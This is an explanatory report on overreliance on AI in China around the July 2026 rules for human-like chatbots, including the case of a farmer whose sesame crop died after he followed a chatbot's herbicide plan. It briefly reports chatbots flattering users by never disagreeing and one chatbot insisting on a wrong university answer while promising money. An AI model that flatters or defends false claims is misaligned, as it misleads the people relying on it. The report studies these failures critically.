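# Overreliance on AI in China after the July 2026 rules on human-like chatbots

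## How widely is AI used in China, and what changed in July 2026?

Overreliance on AI means trusting or using an AI system more than its reliability or the user's interests justify. It became a legal issue in China on 15 July 2026, when the country's first rules on AI services that offer human-like emotional interaction took effect. In early October, international news coverage brought together several problems that Chinese state media had linked to heavy AI use, including children attached to chatbots and a farmer who lost his sesame crop after following AI advice. By then, about half the population had used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), and the government was working to spread AI further.

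### The number of users

The usual national figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that has surveyed internet use since 1997. CNNIC reported more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The number is an estimate and puts adoption at just over 50 percent, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

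The share of China's population using generative AI rose from 17.7 percent in December 2024 to 36.5 percent in June 2025 and 42.8 percent in December 2025, according to CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The survey counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous half-year, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who talks to one every night. Monthly figures from QuestMobile, a company that measures app traffic, are a better guide to habitual use. It counted 537 million monthly users of generative AI apps in August 2026, 87.5 percent more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告*).

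CNNIC's breakdown by age and occupation dates from December 2025, when its total was 602 million users. The groups below overlap because most children are also students. Each head count is the group's share multiplied by that total.

| Group | Share of generative AI users | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 19 or under | 26.4% | 159 million |
| Students of any age | 30.1% | 181 million |
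| Aged 60 or over | 5.1% | 31 million |
| Retired or out of work | 14.0% | 84 million |
| Farm, forestry and fishery workers | 2.3% | 14 million |

People aged 19 or under are the largest age group in the survey. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports on a separate survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center, which reached more than 8,500 pupils in seven regions in the summer of 2025. Over 60 percent of primary and secondary school pupils had used AI, and nearly one in five used it regularly. Older people are a small but fast-growing group, and CNNIC's count of AI users aged 60 or over rose by 9.4 million in the second half of 2025. Farmers are the least represented of the three groups. Fourteen million of them used AI at the end of 2025, but China's farm workforce is well above 100 million, so it was still unusual for a farmer to consult a chatbot.

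The same survey asked about skills that help people check what a chatbot tells them. Only 27.3 percent of internet users were proficient at searching for information online and telling true from false, and another 33.0 percent had a basic command of it, leaving about four in ten without even that. CNNIC also asked about a wider list of digital skills, such as installing software or editing a document. It found that 57.8 percent of urban internet users were proficient in at least one of them, compared with 33.2 percent of rural users and 20.3 percent of those aged 60 or over. These figures cover internet users in general, and AI users are probably more skilled on average.

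### Doubao

Doubao is the most popular chatbot in China. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, launched it in August 2023, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. It is a general-purpose chatbot, an AI assistant that answers questions and does tasks of any kind, and can also just chat. Apps like it have also let people build or pick a custom persona, such as a virtual partner. Chinese apps call these personas "agents", a word that has a different meaning elsewhere in the AI industry.

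Doubao had 157 million monthly users in August 2025, according to Chow. By May 2026 it had 382 million, compared with 167 million for Qwen, the chatbot of the e-commerce group Alibaba, and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to QuestMobile data reported by TechNode (2026). QuestMobile's latest count, for September 2026, is 419 million, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). The September total is not strictly comparable with the earlier two because it also includes people who reach Doubao through mini-programs, small applications that run inside other apps. Daily users passed 200 million by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026).

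Most of this use is light. 凤凰网科技 reported that the average Doubao user opened it 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes on it that month, or two to three visits a day of under two minutes each. Both figures were 6 to 8 percent lower than in the previous quarter. These averages are consistent with people asking quick questions, but they don't rule out a minority who spend hours a day in conversation. With several hundred million users, even a fraction of one percent is more than a million people, and their use would barely affect QuestMobile's averages.

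Doubao was also the exclusive AI partner of the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year's Eve show of the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV), and ByteDance counted more than 1.9 billion interactions with it that night, according to *Seniors cautiously adopt AI into their daily lives* (Li, 2026).

### AI Plus

Both companies and government policy have driven the spread of chatbots in China. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus, the national policy of spreading AI through industry, services, government and daily life. Its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its targets are for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and similar applications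 to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. CNNIC's adoption rate, which reached 50 percent in mid-2026, does not directly measure progress toward these targets, because it counts people who have used a chatbot or similar tool in the past six months, while the targets concern devices and applications.

Ministries have since written plans for their own sectors. Five government bodies want grassroots clinics to be widely using AI to assist with diagnosis and treatment by 2027, according to CNNIC. In June 2026 the State Council published a plan for rural modernisation that made the use of AI and "smart agriculture" an important goal, and developers released several AI models built specifically for farming over the preceding year, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), a report from CCTV's news service, 央视新闻. The chatbot a farmer already has on a phone is more likely to be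 a general-purpose one than one of these specialist models.

China's leadership has kept promoting AI since the July rules. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly called for full implementation of AI Plus, according to *7亿用户之后* (2026), an article in the telecoms industry newspaper 人民邮电报. The article also reports, mostly as good news, that generative AI has moved from a trial period into one in which people use it and even depend on it.

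### The July 2026 rules

China already regulated generative AI before 2026. Interim measures from 2023 set general duties for companies that offer it to the public, and a labelling rule from 2025 requires both visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content. Those rules deal mainly with what a system produces, while the July 2026 rules deal with the relationship a person may form with it.

Their full name is the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the Measures). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and AI regulator, published a draft for public comment on 27 December 2025. It issued the final text on 10 April 2026, jointly with four other central government departments (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The four include the National Development and Reform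 Commission, the state planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). The Measures took effect on 15 July. Chinese regulators often use "interim" for rules in a new field that they expect to revise, and the word does not mean that the rules lapse on a fixed date.

The Measures cover AI services for the public in China that simulate a person's traits, thinking and manner of speaking to offer sustained emotional interaction. This account calls them human-like interactive services. The stated purpose of the Measures is to promote the healthy development and regulated use of these services, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. The CAC official Jiang cites gave more specific reasons, including possible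 harm to minors, risks to people's health and safety, and ethical problems.

Regulators wanted AI companions to spread, but they also wanted to limit the effects on the people who use them most. The Measures forbid companies to foster emotional dependence but encourage them to offer human-like services for childcare and for keeping old people company, Science and Technology Daily reports.

### Two forms of overreliance

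A definition based on "sustained emotional interaction" fits some kinds of overreliance much better than others. Overreliance takes two main forms, and the cases in the Chinese coverage are split between them.

One kind of harm occurs when people act on wrong advice from a chatbot. AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state something false as fact. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. Li describes a retired professor in Xi'an who uses Doubao for almost everything. He asked it to polish a post about a well-known local meat seller and did not look closely at the result. His followers soon pointed out that a character in the seller's name was wrong. He was only a little embarrassed, but a similar mistake about a pesticide or a medicine would do much more harm. Li also cites a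 2025 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which nearly 30 percent of AI users were almost completely unaware that chatbots can make things up.

The other is emotional dependence, in which a person needs a chatbot for comfort or company at the expense of relationships with other people. This can happen even if everything the chatbot says is true. Getting comfort from a chatbot is not enough to count as dependence, because plenty of people do so without any obvious loss. Another of Li's interviewees, a man living in the United States, said that his mother in China shares personal reflections with an AI and looks to it for emotional support. He was not worried, because he thought the AI filled a gap and made family relations more harmonious. If he is right, his mother is not dependent on it, but an outsider would have trouble telling, and he might too, since he lives 11,000 kilometres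 away.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users probably feeds both forms of overreliance. The professor in Xi'an said, laughing, that Doubao "never argues with you". Constant agreement makes a chatbot pleasant to return to for company, but it also means the chatbot won't object to a bad plan when someone asks it for advice.

The two forms leave very different evidence. Wrong advice can leave a chat log, a date and a measurable financial loss, so an investigator can ask whether the person would have done the same thing without the AI. Dependence builds up slowly, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely, so cause and effect are hard to separate. National statistics also cover advice better than dependence. CNNIC found that 76.0 percent of generative AI users ask it questions, 30.6 percent use it for help in daily life and 30.1 percent use it for entertainment, but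 its list of purposes doesn't include company or emotional support. In the survey of schoolchildren that Zou reported, 71 percent of respondents said they use AI for homework and over 35 percent said they chat with it or share their feelings with it. The second figure combines idle chat with confiding, so it can't serve as a rate of dependence.

### State media

Much of the evidence about overreliance in China comes from state media, meaning news outlets that the Chinese party-state owns or runs. The best known are Xinhua, the newspaper People's Daily, CCTV, China News Service and the English-language China Daily. Provinces and cities also have their own outlets. One is Hualong (华龙网), which published *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026) and describes itself as the official news portal of the Chongqing Party committee and government.

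Commercial outlets such as the business magazine Caixin have private or mixed owners and depend on readers, advertisers or investors, but the state still constrains them. Chinese regulators license online news, censors can order any outlet to drop a story, and the CAC keeps a list of outlets whose news other websites may reprint, from which it removed Caixin in 2021. The party-state appoints the editors of state media and expects them to convey its policy as well as report the news, whereas commercial editors mainly have to avoid going against it. State media also publish real investigations, and some state-owned papers rely on commercial revenue and behave much like commercial outlets. A story isn't necessarily false because a state-owned outlet published it, but the ownership is a reason to ask why editors chose to run it.

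State outlets also often copy one another. When CNNIC announced the 700 million figure on 29 September, China National Radio's website carried CCTV's report shortly after 2 p.m. Hualong published an item under the same headline about an hour later, with a link to CCTV, and Xinhua published its own version that evening. All of them drew on one CNNIC report. Similarly, a dozen articles about a child or a farmer may all come from one reporter's interview.

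## What did the October 2026 reports say, and where did the stories come from?

International coverage in early October 2026 collected stories that Chinese media had published in August. On 2 October the Hindi-language Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) ran an article about AI becoming a problem for China. It gives three examples, which it credits to Chinese state media without naming an outlet. A farmer who asked AI for advice lost 25 acres of crops. Children had become so attached to chatbots that they wanted their parents to talk to them in the same way. The characters in AI-made dramas looked almost identical.

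The byline is the newspaper's "Digital Desk", which suggests that Jagran condensed a news agency's report. The article doesn't name any chatbot. It mentions new Chinese rules and judicial guidelines on AI, and a meeting the week before at which Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control. It also quotes Scott Singer, who co-directs work on China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He said the Communist Party accepts that social problems will grow as the technology develops. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer had already described the country's rapid adoption of AI as a live experiment that other governments could learn from.

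### The farmer

The farmer is a 67-year-old man from Chuzhou, in the eastern province of Anhui. The reports give only his surname, Wu. The earliest dated version is *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which the Guangzhou newspaper 新快报 (New Express) put online at 1:41 p.m. on 1 August. New Express probably didn't do the reporting, because 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), posted two days later, opens with almost the same text and credits it to Lizhi News, the news app of the state broadcaster in neighbouring Jiangsu province. A Lizhi reporter interviewed Wu, read his conversation with the AI, asked a pesticide shop and an agricultural technician about the herbicide, and contacted the AI company's customer service.

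The Lizhi report refers to the product only as "AI software". 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), also from 3 August, names it as Doubao and cites the Anhui outlet 安徽视讯. Its reporter called the province's farm advice hotline, where staff said farmers should not treat an algorithm as their only expert.

CCTV made it a national story. On 9 August, 潇湘晨报's *大爷听AI洒农药150亩苗一夜枯萎* (2026) reposted a CCTV News video with a one-sentence summary that matches the opening of the Lizhi report word for word. CCTV may have filmed its own footage, but its text came from the provincial report. Two days later, CCTV used the case as a public warning in a second item, preserved in 深圳新闻网's *农户误信AI建议150亩芝麻全毁* (2026), under a hashtag about AI risks that people need to know. CCTV told viewers to check repeatedly before following AI advice on anything involving living things or safety.

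Foreign media were already reporting the story seven weeks before the October round-up. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) appeared in Malaysia on 11 August and credited China Press, a Chinese-language Malaysian newspaper. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* followed on 12 August.

Some later accounts got details wrong. TechSpot took the story from Tom's Hardware, an American technology site, which had taken it from CTWANT, a Taiwanese news site. The herbicide that killed the sesame was fomesafen, but TechSpot called it "flusulfasulfaether" and then identified it as flufenacet, a different herbicide. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor. Its entry, *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), gives the field's size as 150 acres instead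 of the 150 mu in the Chinese reports. A mu is a Chinese unit of farmland, and 150 mu is 10 hectares, or about 25 acres, so the entry overstates the loss sixfold. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated. *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, a separate public record of AI failures, gives the correct area, as does Jagran.

### The children

The closest match for the second example is a People's Daily (人民日报) report of 17 August 2026, *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* It opens with a 10-year-old boy, Hehe, asking his father, "Why can't you chat with me like AI does?" The father realised only then that his son had been talking to a chatbot for a long time.

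Two days later, the Beijing Daily commentary *别让孩子被"虚拟陪伴"困住* (肖, 2026) included the same question but gave the boy's age as eight. It also repeated the other case from the People's Daily report, a 15-year-old girl in therapy whose "vital friend" turned out to be an AI, and one of the report's survey figures. Given how much else the two articles share, it seems more likely that the commentary got the boy's age wrong than that two boys said nearly the same thing to their fathers.

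Jagran's version refers to "children" in general rather than to one boy. The People's Daily report does say that his experience is not unusual, citing a therapist's observations and a survey. But the survey covered whether pupils confided in AI and whether they would rather talk to it than to people. The report's evidence that children want a parent to talk like a chatbot is this boy's remark.

State media had raised the general issue a month earlier, when the Measures took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026) quoted Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that children and older adults are especially prone to becoming attached to AI because it is always available, patient and compliant.

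### Timeline

The dates fall into three layers: when something happened, when Chinese media reported it, and when foreign media picked it up.

| Example | When it happened | Chinese reports | Foreign reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer's sesame crop | Wu asked the AI on 10 July 2026 | 1 August, then CCTV by 9 August | 11 and 12 August, then 2 October |
| Boy who wanted his father to chat like AI | No date given; the survey dates from 2025 | 17 August | 2 October |
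| Look-alike drama characters | Over several months of 2026 | Early to mid-August | 2 October |

Wu asked for his spraying plan five days before the Measures took effect. The Lizhi report doesn't say when he sprayed, but The Star reports that he noticed the damage the day after he asked, so he had almost certainly sprayed before the Measures applied. The survey of schoolchildren dates from 2025, the year before the Measures. The dramas built up through the first half of 2026, both before and after the rules were finalized.

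The reports of these problems came out after the July rules, but none of the three examples clearly began after the Measures took effect, and none can show that the Measures failed. The examples reflect what Chinese editors chose to cover in the first five weeks of the new rules.

### AI-made micro-dramas

Micro-dramas are serials with very short episodes, made mainly for phones. Qian (2026) reports in *Is Half of China’s AI Making Slop?* that, according to China's broadcasting regulator, more than 90 percent of the roughly 430,000 micro-dramas released from January to August 2026 were AI productions. The total works out to about 1,770 new dramas a day. Qian also describes these AI productions as "involving" AI production, so the 90 percent may include dramas that used AI for only part of the work.

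AI has made these dramas much cheaper and faster to produce. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series whose first three episodes each drew more than a million likes on Douyin. Three people made it, all born after 2000. One of them said small teams had little chance of making anything so ambitious with live actors.

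Most AI dramas do much less well. Lu (2026), in *China's short-drama platform begins to curb AI's 'one-face-fits-all' problem*, cites an early August commentary in People's Daily. It said AI productions made up more than 95 percent of new micro-dramas over the previous six months, but their total viewing was still far below that of dramas with human performers. Lu's article, from the state-owned Global Times, is the closest match for Jagran's third example. It compares three dramas whose middle-aged heroines have the same straight eyebrows and large double eyelids, and smile and cry in very similar ways. Viewers on the social network Weibo complained that men and women, young and old, all had the same face. Some who watched several of these dramas in a row found the characters almost human and unsettling.

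The response Lu describes came from Hongguo, ByteDance's free micro-drama app, not from the regulator. Hongguo had about 430 million users in September, slightly more than Doubao. In a notice, it asked creators not to use very similar faces across different productions and characters, to check their own work, and to replace problem content. It also announced a campaign against "high-frequency AI faces", repetitive content and unauthorised material. Lu does not say how many dramas the app changed or removed.

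Hongguo was already removing dramas suspected of using people's faces without consent, which is a separate problem from sameness. In the first quarter of 2026 it removed 1,718 animated dramas that broke its rules, including 670 that it suspected of this, China Daily (2026) reported in May. On 3 August Douyin Group, the ByteDance business that runs Douyin, launched a tool that lets creators check a drama for possible infringement before release. Preventing infringement could make sameness worse, because a creator who stops copying real actors and uses the model's default face may well end up with the same face as everyone else.

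Harsono (2026), in *Why China is seriously cultivating AI entertainment*, argues that Chinese policymakers are using both rules and support to make AI entertainment the basis of a new cultural economy. If so, the broadcasting regulator has little reason to want fewer AI dramas, though it may want to improve their quality.

Actors have the most obvious grievance. A young actor in China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) said even day jobs that once paid more than 1,000 yuan ($150) had become hard to get. A friend of his at Hengdian, one of the country's main production centres, said some actors there had left to work as costumed performers at tourist sites. The newspaper calls this anecdotal. The same thing is happening in music. ABC News' *From stand-up to virtual singers, AI is reshaping entertainment in China* (2026), an Associated Press story from 3 December,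 describes a Beijing producer who switched from human singers to virtual ones and had laid off about half of his roughly 50 employees.

### Has China's AI gone astray?

In October the argument over micro-dramas moved from their quality to whether China was wasting its AI on them. Qian traces the dispute to COL Group, a listed digital-content company. On 3 June COL told investors that short dramas and video generation accounted for 55 percent of the tokens China's AI used, compared with 24 percent for e-commerce and marketing and 15 percent for software development. Tokens are the small units in which AI models process text, images and video, and AI companies often charge by the token.

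The figure attracted wide attention only in October, when it circulated under a headline about China using half of its computing power to make AI slop, meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. It was paired with a claim that the United States, by comparison, spent 58 percent of its tokens on coding, research and automating businesses. Commentators revived a line the writer Lu Xun used in 1933, that foreigners made gunpowder into bullets while China made it into firecrackers.

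People's Daily replied on 21 October with a commentary that warned readers against the claim that China's AI had "gone astray". It rejected the comparison as simplistic and listed uses of AI in Chinese science and industry. The op-ed column of Southern Daily, the Communist Party newspaper in Guangdong province, made a similar case the same day, as Beijing News had on 18 October. ByteDance also disputed the figures, saying that video generation used only about 10 percent of its computing capacity.

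The evidence for the 55 percent figure is weak. COL had an interest in telling investors that its field was the largest. Caixin found the same figure in a 30 September report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed think tank, but the report is no longer on the academy's website. The academy may have repeated COL's figure rather than measured its own, since COL's came first and the two are identical. An executive at Runjian, a company that sells computing for AI, also said that video takes more than half of all tokens, but she was giving her own impression.

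Qian tested whether the micro-dramas alone could account for so much:

- Suppose that all 430,000 dramas were entirely AI-generated and that each ran to 200 minutes. At the token rates for high-definition video, the finished footage would take about 251 trillion tokens.
- Suppose also that creators generated ten times as much footage as they kept. The total rises to about 2,500 trillion.
- China was using 140 trillion tokens a day in March, which comes to about 34,000 trillion over eight months.

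On those assumptions, the dramas used 7.4 percent of the total. The share would reach 55 percent only if creators generated about 75 minutes of footage for every minute they kept. Some creators describe generating the same shot dozens of times, so the estimate could be too low, but Qian's other assumptions are generous. If the estimate is right, the remaining video tokens would have to come from other kinds of video.

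Even if the 55 percent were right, it would be a poor measure of priorities. A five-second clip from ByteDance's video model takes around 100,000 tokens, about as many as 200 chatbot answers, so people could ask AI far more questions than they make clips and still use most of their tokens on video. ByteDance's 10 percent doesn't refute COL's figure, because it is a share of one company's computing capacity rather than of the whole country's tokens.

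### A complaint about quality

The drama example doesn't belong with the other two. Wu trusted a machine's advice and lost a crop, and the boy preferred a chatbot's conversation to his father's. Someone who watches a drama with a familiar-looking heroine isn't relying on AI for anything, and the people who complained about the faces had noticed the fault themselves. Some viewers may watch too much, but that is also true of dramas with human actors. The Measures were written for services that hold conversations with people, which a recorded drama doesn't do.

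The case for calling it overreliance is stronger for producers. They have filled the market with AI dramas that people watch much less than human-made ones, so they seem to be using the tool more than its results justify. But AI dramas are cheap enough to make that a studio may profit from a small audience. In that case, each studio is acting sensibly even if the market fills up with near-copies. Actors are worse off, and so are viewers, who have more to sift through.

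Qian agrees that the dramas' shoddy production deserves criticism but objects to the idea that enjoying them must serve a useful purpose. In Qian's view, they appeal to people because they offer a break from a society that judges people and technologies by their productivity, and the same pressure to be productive makes people embarrassed about watching them.

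## How did AI advice destroy a sesame crop?

In July 2026 Wu, the farmer from Chuzhou, sprayed 150 mu (about 25 acres) of sesame seedlings with a mixture that a chatbot had recommended. One of the four products in it was a soybean herbicide that also kills sesame, and by the next day the crop was dying. Some accounts say 150 acres, which may be a machine translation error, since the AI Incident Database lists a Chinese article whose translated headline changes mu to acres.

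### A year of good advice

Wu told Lizhi News that he had been using the AI software for more than a year and now asked it everything, including when to spray and fertilise, according to the reprint in 齐鲁晚报's *“我什么都问AI”，农户按AI给的除草除虫办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). He half-doubted its answers at first, but they seemed fairly complete, and over time he began following all its recommendations. Its earlier advice had also matched what he saw on the farm, according to 蕃新聞's *全都問、全部信　陸農夫照著AI噴農藥　150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), a Taiwanese retelling of the Lizhi report.

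The technology company Tencent and some local governments encouraged people to use chatbots for farming, including for advice on pesticides. Yang (2025), in *Smart Earth*, describes a course for more than 200 grassroots officials in a county in Guangdong, which Tencent ran in April 2025 with state media and local governments. It taught them to use Tencent's general-purpose chatbot, Yuanbao, for tasks such as adjusting pesticide doses and writing legal documents. In the north-east, a slogan painted on a wall urged farmers to ask Yuanbao how to care for sows after birth. Some local governments had built specialist tools instead. Xiong'an, a new development area near Beijing, launched a farming chatbot trained on data from experts and experienced farmers.

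Older farmers may find a general-purpose chatbot easier to use than specialist software. Yang cites an estimate in state media that fewer than 5 percent of China's farmers can use agricultural apps without help. Anyone who can type or dictate a question can use a chatbot, and it will answer questions about rice, sesame or homework in the same confident tone.

### The question of 10 July

Wu began the 10 July conversation by asking how to clear weeds from a rice paddy, according to 蕃新聞. He then asked about weeds and pests in his sesame, and finally asked for a full plan for spraying by drone. The chatbot produced what it called a complete aerial weed and pest control plan for a hundred mu of sesame, with two herbicides and two insecticides. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field by drone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*.

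The next day, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. Wu asked the chatbot why, and it replied that fomesafen, one of the herbicides in its plan, was the cause.

蕃新聞 and The Star both put the loss at 150,000 yuan or more, about $22,500. Neither explains who made the estimate, and the reprinted Lizhi text doesn't include one. The figure is exactly 1,000 yuan per mu, which looks like a rough value for the lost harvest rather than the total Wu had spent. If he managed to replant, he lost less than that.

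Using a drone made Wu's loss much larger. A peach farmer in Jiangsu told Yang that a drone sprays 10 mu in about half an hour, which would take him around five hours by hand. At those speeds, a drone would spray Wu's field in less than a day, while a person would need about 75 hours. A farmer spraying by hand might have covered 20 mu on the first day and found dead seedlings the next morning, with most of the crop untouched. Wu could have limited the damage in the same way by spraying one strip and waiting a day.

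### What was in the mixture

Several English reports garbled the names of the four products, so their readers could not check the recipe. The table lists the Chinese names from 凤凰网, the correct English names, and the versions in ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese farmer trusted AI advice successfuly for a year* (2026).

| Chinese name | Correct English name | Garbled version | What it kills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
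| 高效氟吡甲禾灵 | Haloxyfop-P-methyl | "High-efficiency flupyrimethalin" | Grass weeds |
| 氟磺胺草醚 | Fomesafen | "Flusulfasulfaether" | Broadleaf plants |
| 噻虫嗪 | Thiamethoxam | "Thiamethoxazine" | Sap-sucking insects, such as aphids |
| 甲维盐 | Emamectin benzoate | "Methyl salt" | Caterpillars |

The errors seem to come from software that translated the names piece by piece. "Methyl salt", for example, translates only the first and last of the three characters in the short Chinese name for emamectin benzoate.

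The two herbicides kill different kinds of plants. Haloxyfop-P-methyl blocks an enzyme that grasses need to make fatty acids. Most broadleaf plants have a form of the enzyme that the herbicide doesn't affect, so farmers can spray it over a broadleaf crop to kill the grass. Sesame is a broadleaf plant, so haloxyfop-P-methyl was a reasonable choice.

Fomesafen blocks an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll. A half-finished pigment then builds up in the leaf, and in sunlight it produces a reactive form of oxygen that breaks open the plant's cells. Soybeans survive because they break fomesafen down quickly. Sesame can't do this fast enough, and its seedlings have little leaf area to lose.

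A pesticide dealer near Wu's farm told Lizhi that fomesafen is a herbicide for soybean fields and that farmers can't spray it on sesame. An agricultural technician added that some other crops tolerate it, but only if the farmer sprays the weeds and not the crop. A drone can't do that, because it sprays everything beneath it. Wu had asked for a plan that suited a drone, which ruled out the only method that might have made fomesafen usable around a sensitive crop.

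The agriculture department of Heilongjiang, a major soybean province, advises farmers not to plant sunflowers, rapeseed, flax, potatoes, vegetables or several cereals for a year in fields that received a high dose of fomesafen (黑龙江省农业农村厅, *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*). The guidance does not mention sesame, but sunflowers, rapeseed and flax are also broadleaf oil crops. The warning concerns only what remains in the soil, whereas Wu sprayed the living plants. If his dose was high, the residue could also limit what he can grow next, which the loss estimate may not include.

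The evidence that fomesafen killed the crop is good but incomplete. The chatbot's explanation adds little, because a chatbot will usually supply a plausible cause when a user asks for one. The speed of the damage is better evidence, since fomesafen can scorch leaves within a day, while haloxyfop-P-methyl usually takes a week or more to kill even the grasses it targets. The Star reports that technicians inspected the field, but in the Lizhi text a technician only describes how the herbicide behaves. Neither report mentions a laboratory test or the dose Wu used.

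### Why the plan looked plausible

Three of the four products made sense for sesame. Aphids and caterpillars both attack it, and haloxyfop-P-methyl would have killed the grass. There was also a reason to include the fourth, a herbicide for broadleaf weeds, because haloxyfop-P-methyl doesn't kill those. Soybean growers commonly use the two herbicides together to control both kinds of weed.

The chatbot's plan was therefore close to a standard soybean treatment, though it was labeled as a plan for sesame. The error may have arisen because language models write by continuing patterns learned from text, and far more has been written about weeds in soybeans than about weeds in sesame. Nobody outside the company can confirm this without access to the model and its search results.

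With his experience, Wu might have noticed an unfamiliar product, but fomesafen is a common herbicide, so he may well have known the name. Growing rice wouldn't have taught him that it was dangerous to sesame.

### The small print and the company's reply

Wu blamed the software for not warning him and told Lizhi that one sentence telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. The conversation did have a line of small print at the top saying that AI output could be wrong and that users should verify it, but Wu said he had never noticed it.

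That line is a poor substitute for the warning Wu wanted, because it appears whether someone asks about a birthday message or a herbicide and doesn't help users tell which answers are dangerous. A warning that fomesafen kills sesame would have been much more useful, but a model that could produce it would probably have left fomesafen out of the plan. A company can still add a prominent reminder to every answer about pesticides, even if it doesn't know which answers are wrong. It is hard to say whether Wu would have heeded one after a year of good results.

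Customer service staff told Lizhi that the software had no knowledge base of its own and built its answers from public information online. They said they would try to find the platform and information responsible. They also recorded Wu's loss, but the reporter had heard nothing more by the time the story ran.

Their explanation is only partly right. Chatbots often search the web, but the underlying model also draws on what it learned in training. If a web page recommends spraying fomesafen on sesame, the company can stop using it as a source, but there may be no such page. If the model instead applied soybean advice to a question about sesame, the company has no source to remove, and the same mistake could recur with another minor crop.

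The company also may not have been ByteDance. 百姓关注 named ByteDance's Doubao, but according to the AI Incident Database, nobody has publicly confirmed which product it was. Doubao's popularity alone makes it a likely candidate.

Staff at the province's farm advice line told the Anhui outlet 安徽视讯 that township technicians could visit a field and county plant-protection stations could examine samples. The outlet also told farmers to have a technician confirm any AI advice on pesticides, and to keep a record of the conversation and the products in case they needed to make a claim, 百姓关注 reports. In 安徽视讯's own item, *ai支招除草致150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a technician compared spraying the whole field with suicide.

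The easiest way to check whether the herbicide was approved for sesame was to read its label. Chinese pesticide labels list the crops a product is approved for, so a fomesafen label should have listed soybeans. It is unclear from the reports whether Wu read the label or who sold him the herbicide. A dealer who asked what he was growing could have stopped him. Zhang Xin, a lawyer in Nanjing, told reporters that the seller's conduct could affect who is liable.

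### The mushroom poisoning and other cases

A poisoning in June 2026 suggests that a better warning might not have saved the sesame crop. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* describes a person who used Doubao to identify wild mushrooms, ate a toxic one and suffered acute kidney failure. According to the entry, the person trusted Doubao despite its explicit warnings.

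The entry is weak evidence because an AI model wrote the summary, as with the OECD's inaccurate sesame entry, and the summary leaves out what Doubao's warnings said and how certain its identification sounded. A reply that opens with a warning not to eat any wild mushroom is very different from one that confidently names a species and adds a caution underneath. If the reply named an edible species, the person may have taken the name as the answer and the caution as a formality.

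Mushroom poisoning was also common in China long before chatbots. China's disease-control centre investigated about 500 incidents involving roughly 1,300 patients in 2023. Some people who now photograph a mushroom for a chatbot would once have asked a neighbour or trusted their own memory. The chatbot may have led this person to eat something they would otherwise have left alone, or they may have intended to eat it anyway.

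In two other Chinese cases, the user caught the mistake. Zhao Lin, a village official in Sichuan, asked an AI model to outline a plan for a million-yuan vegetable-growing project. He told Yang that the result sounded convincing but consisted of vague ideas copied from elsewhere without citations. In 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot stood by its answer and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

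Zhao knew what a proper proposal should contain, and Liang could look up the university, so both could tell that their answers were bad without acting on them. Wu and the mushroom eater found out from the result, when it was too late to change course. Whether people can check an answer before acting on it probably matters more than how often a chatbot is wrong. Even a fairly reliable chatbot is dangerous if a farmer learns of its error only when the crop dies, while people can safely use an unreliable one for work they are able to judge.

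### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem that a machine didn't flag, or to follow a recommendation that is wrong. Wu followed a wrong recommendation, though the label probably contained evidence against it.

His trust was understandable. He was sceptical at first, tested the software on his own farm and came to trust it when its advice worked, which is how most people judge a new adviser. But his test had two weaknesses.

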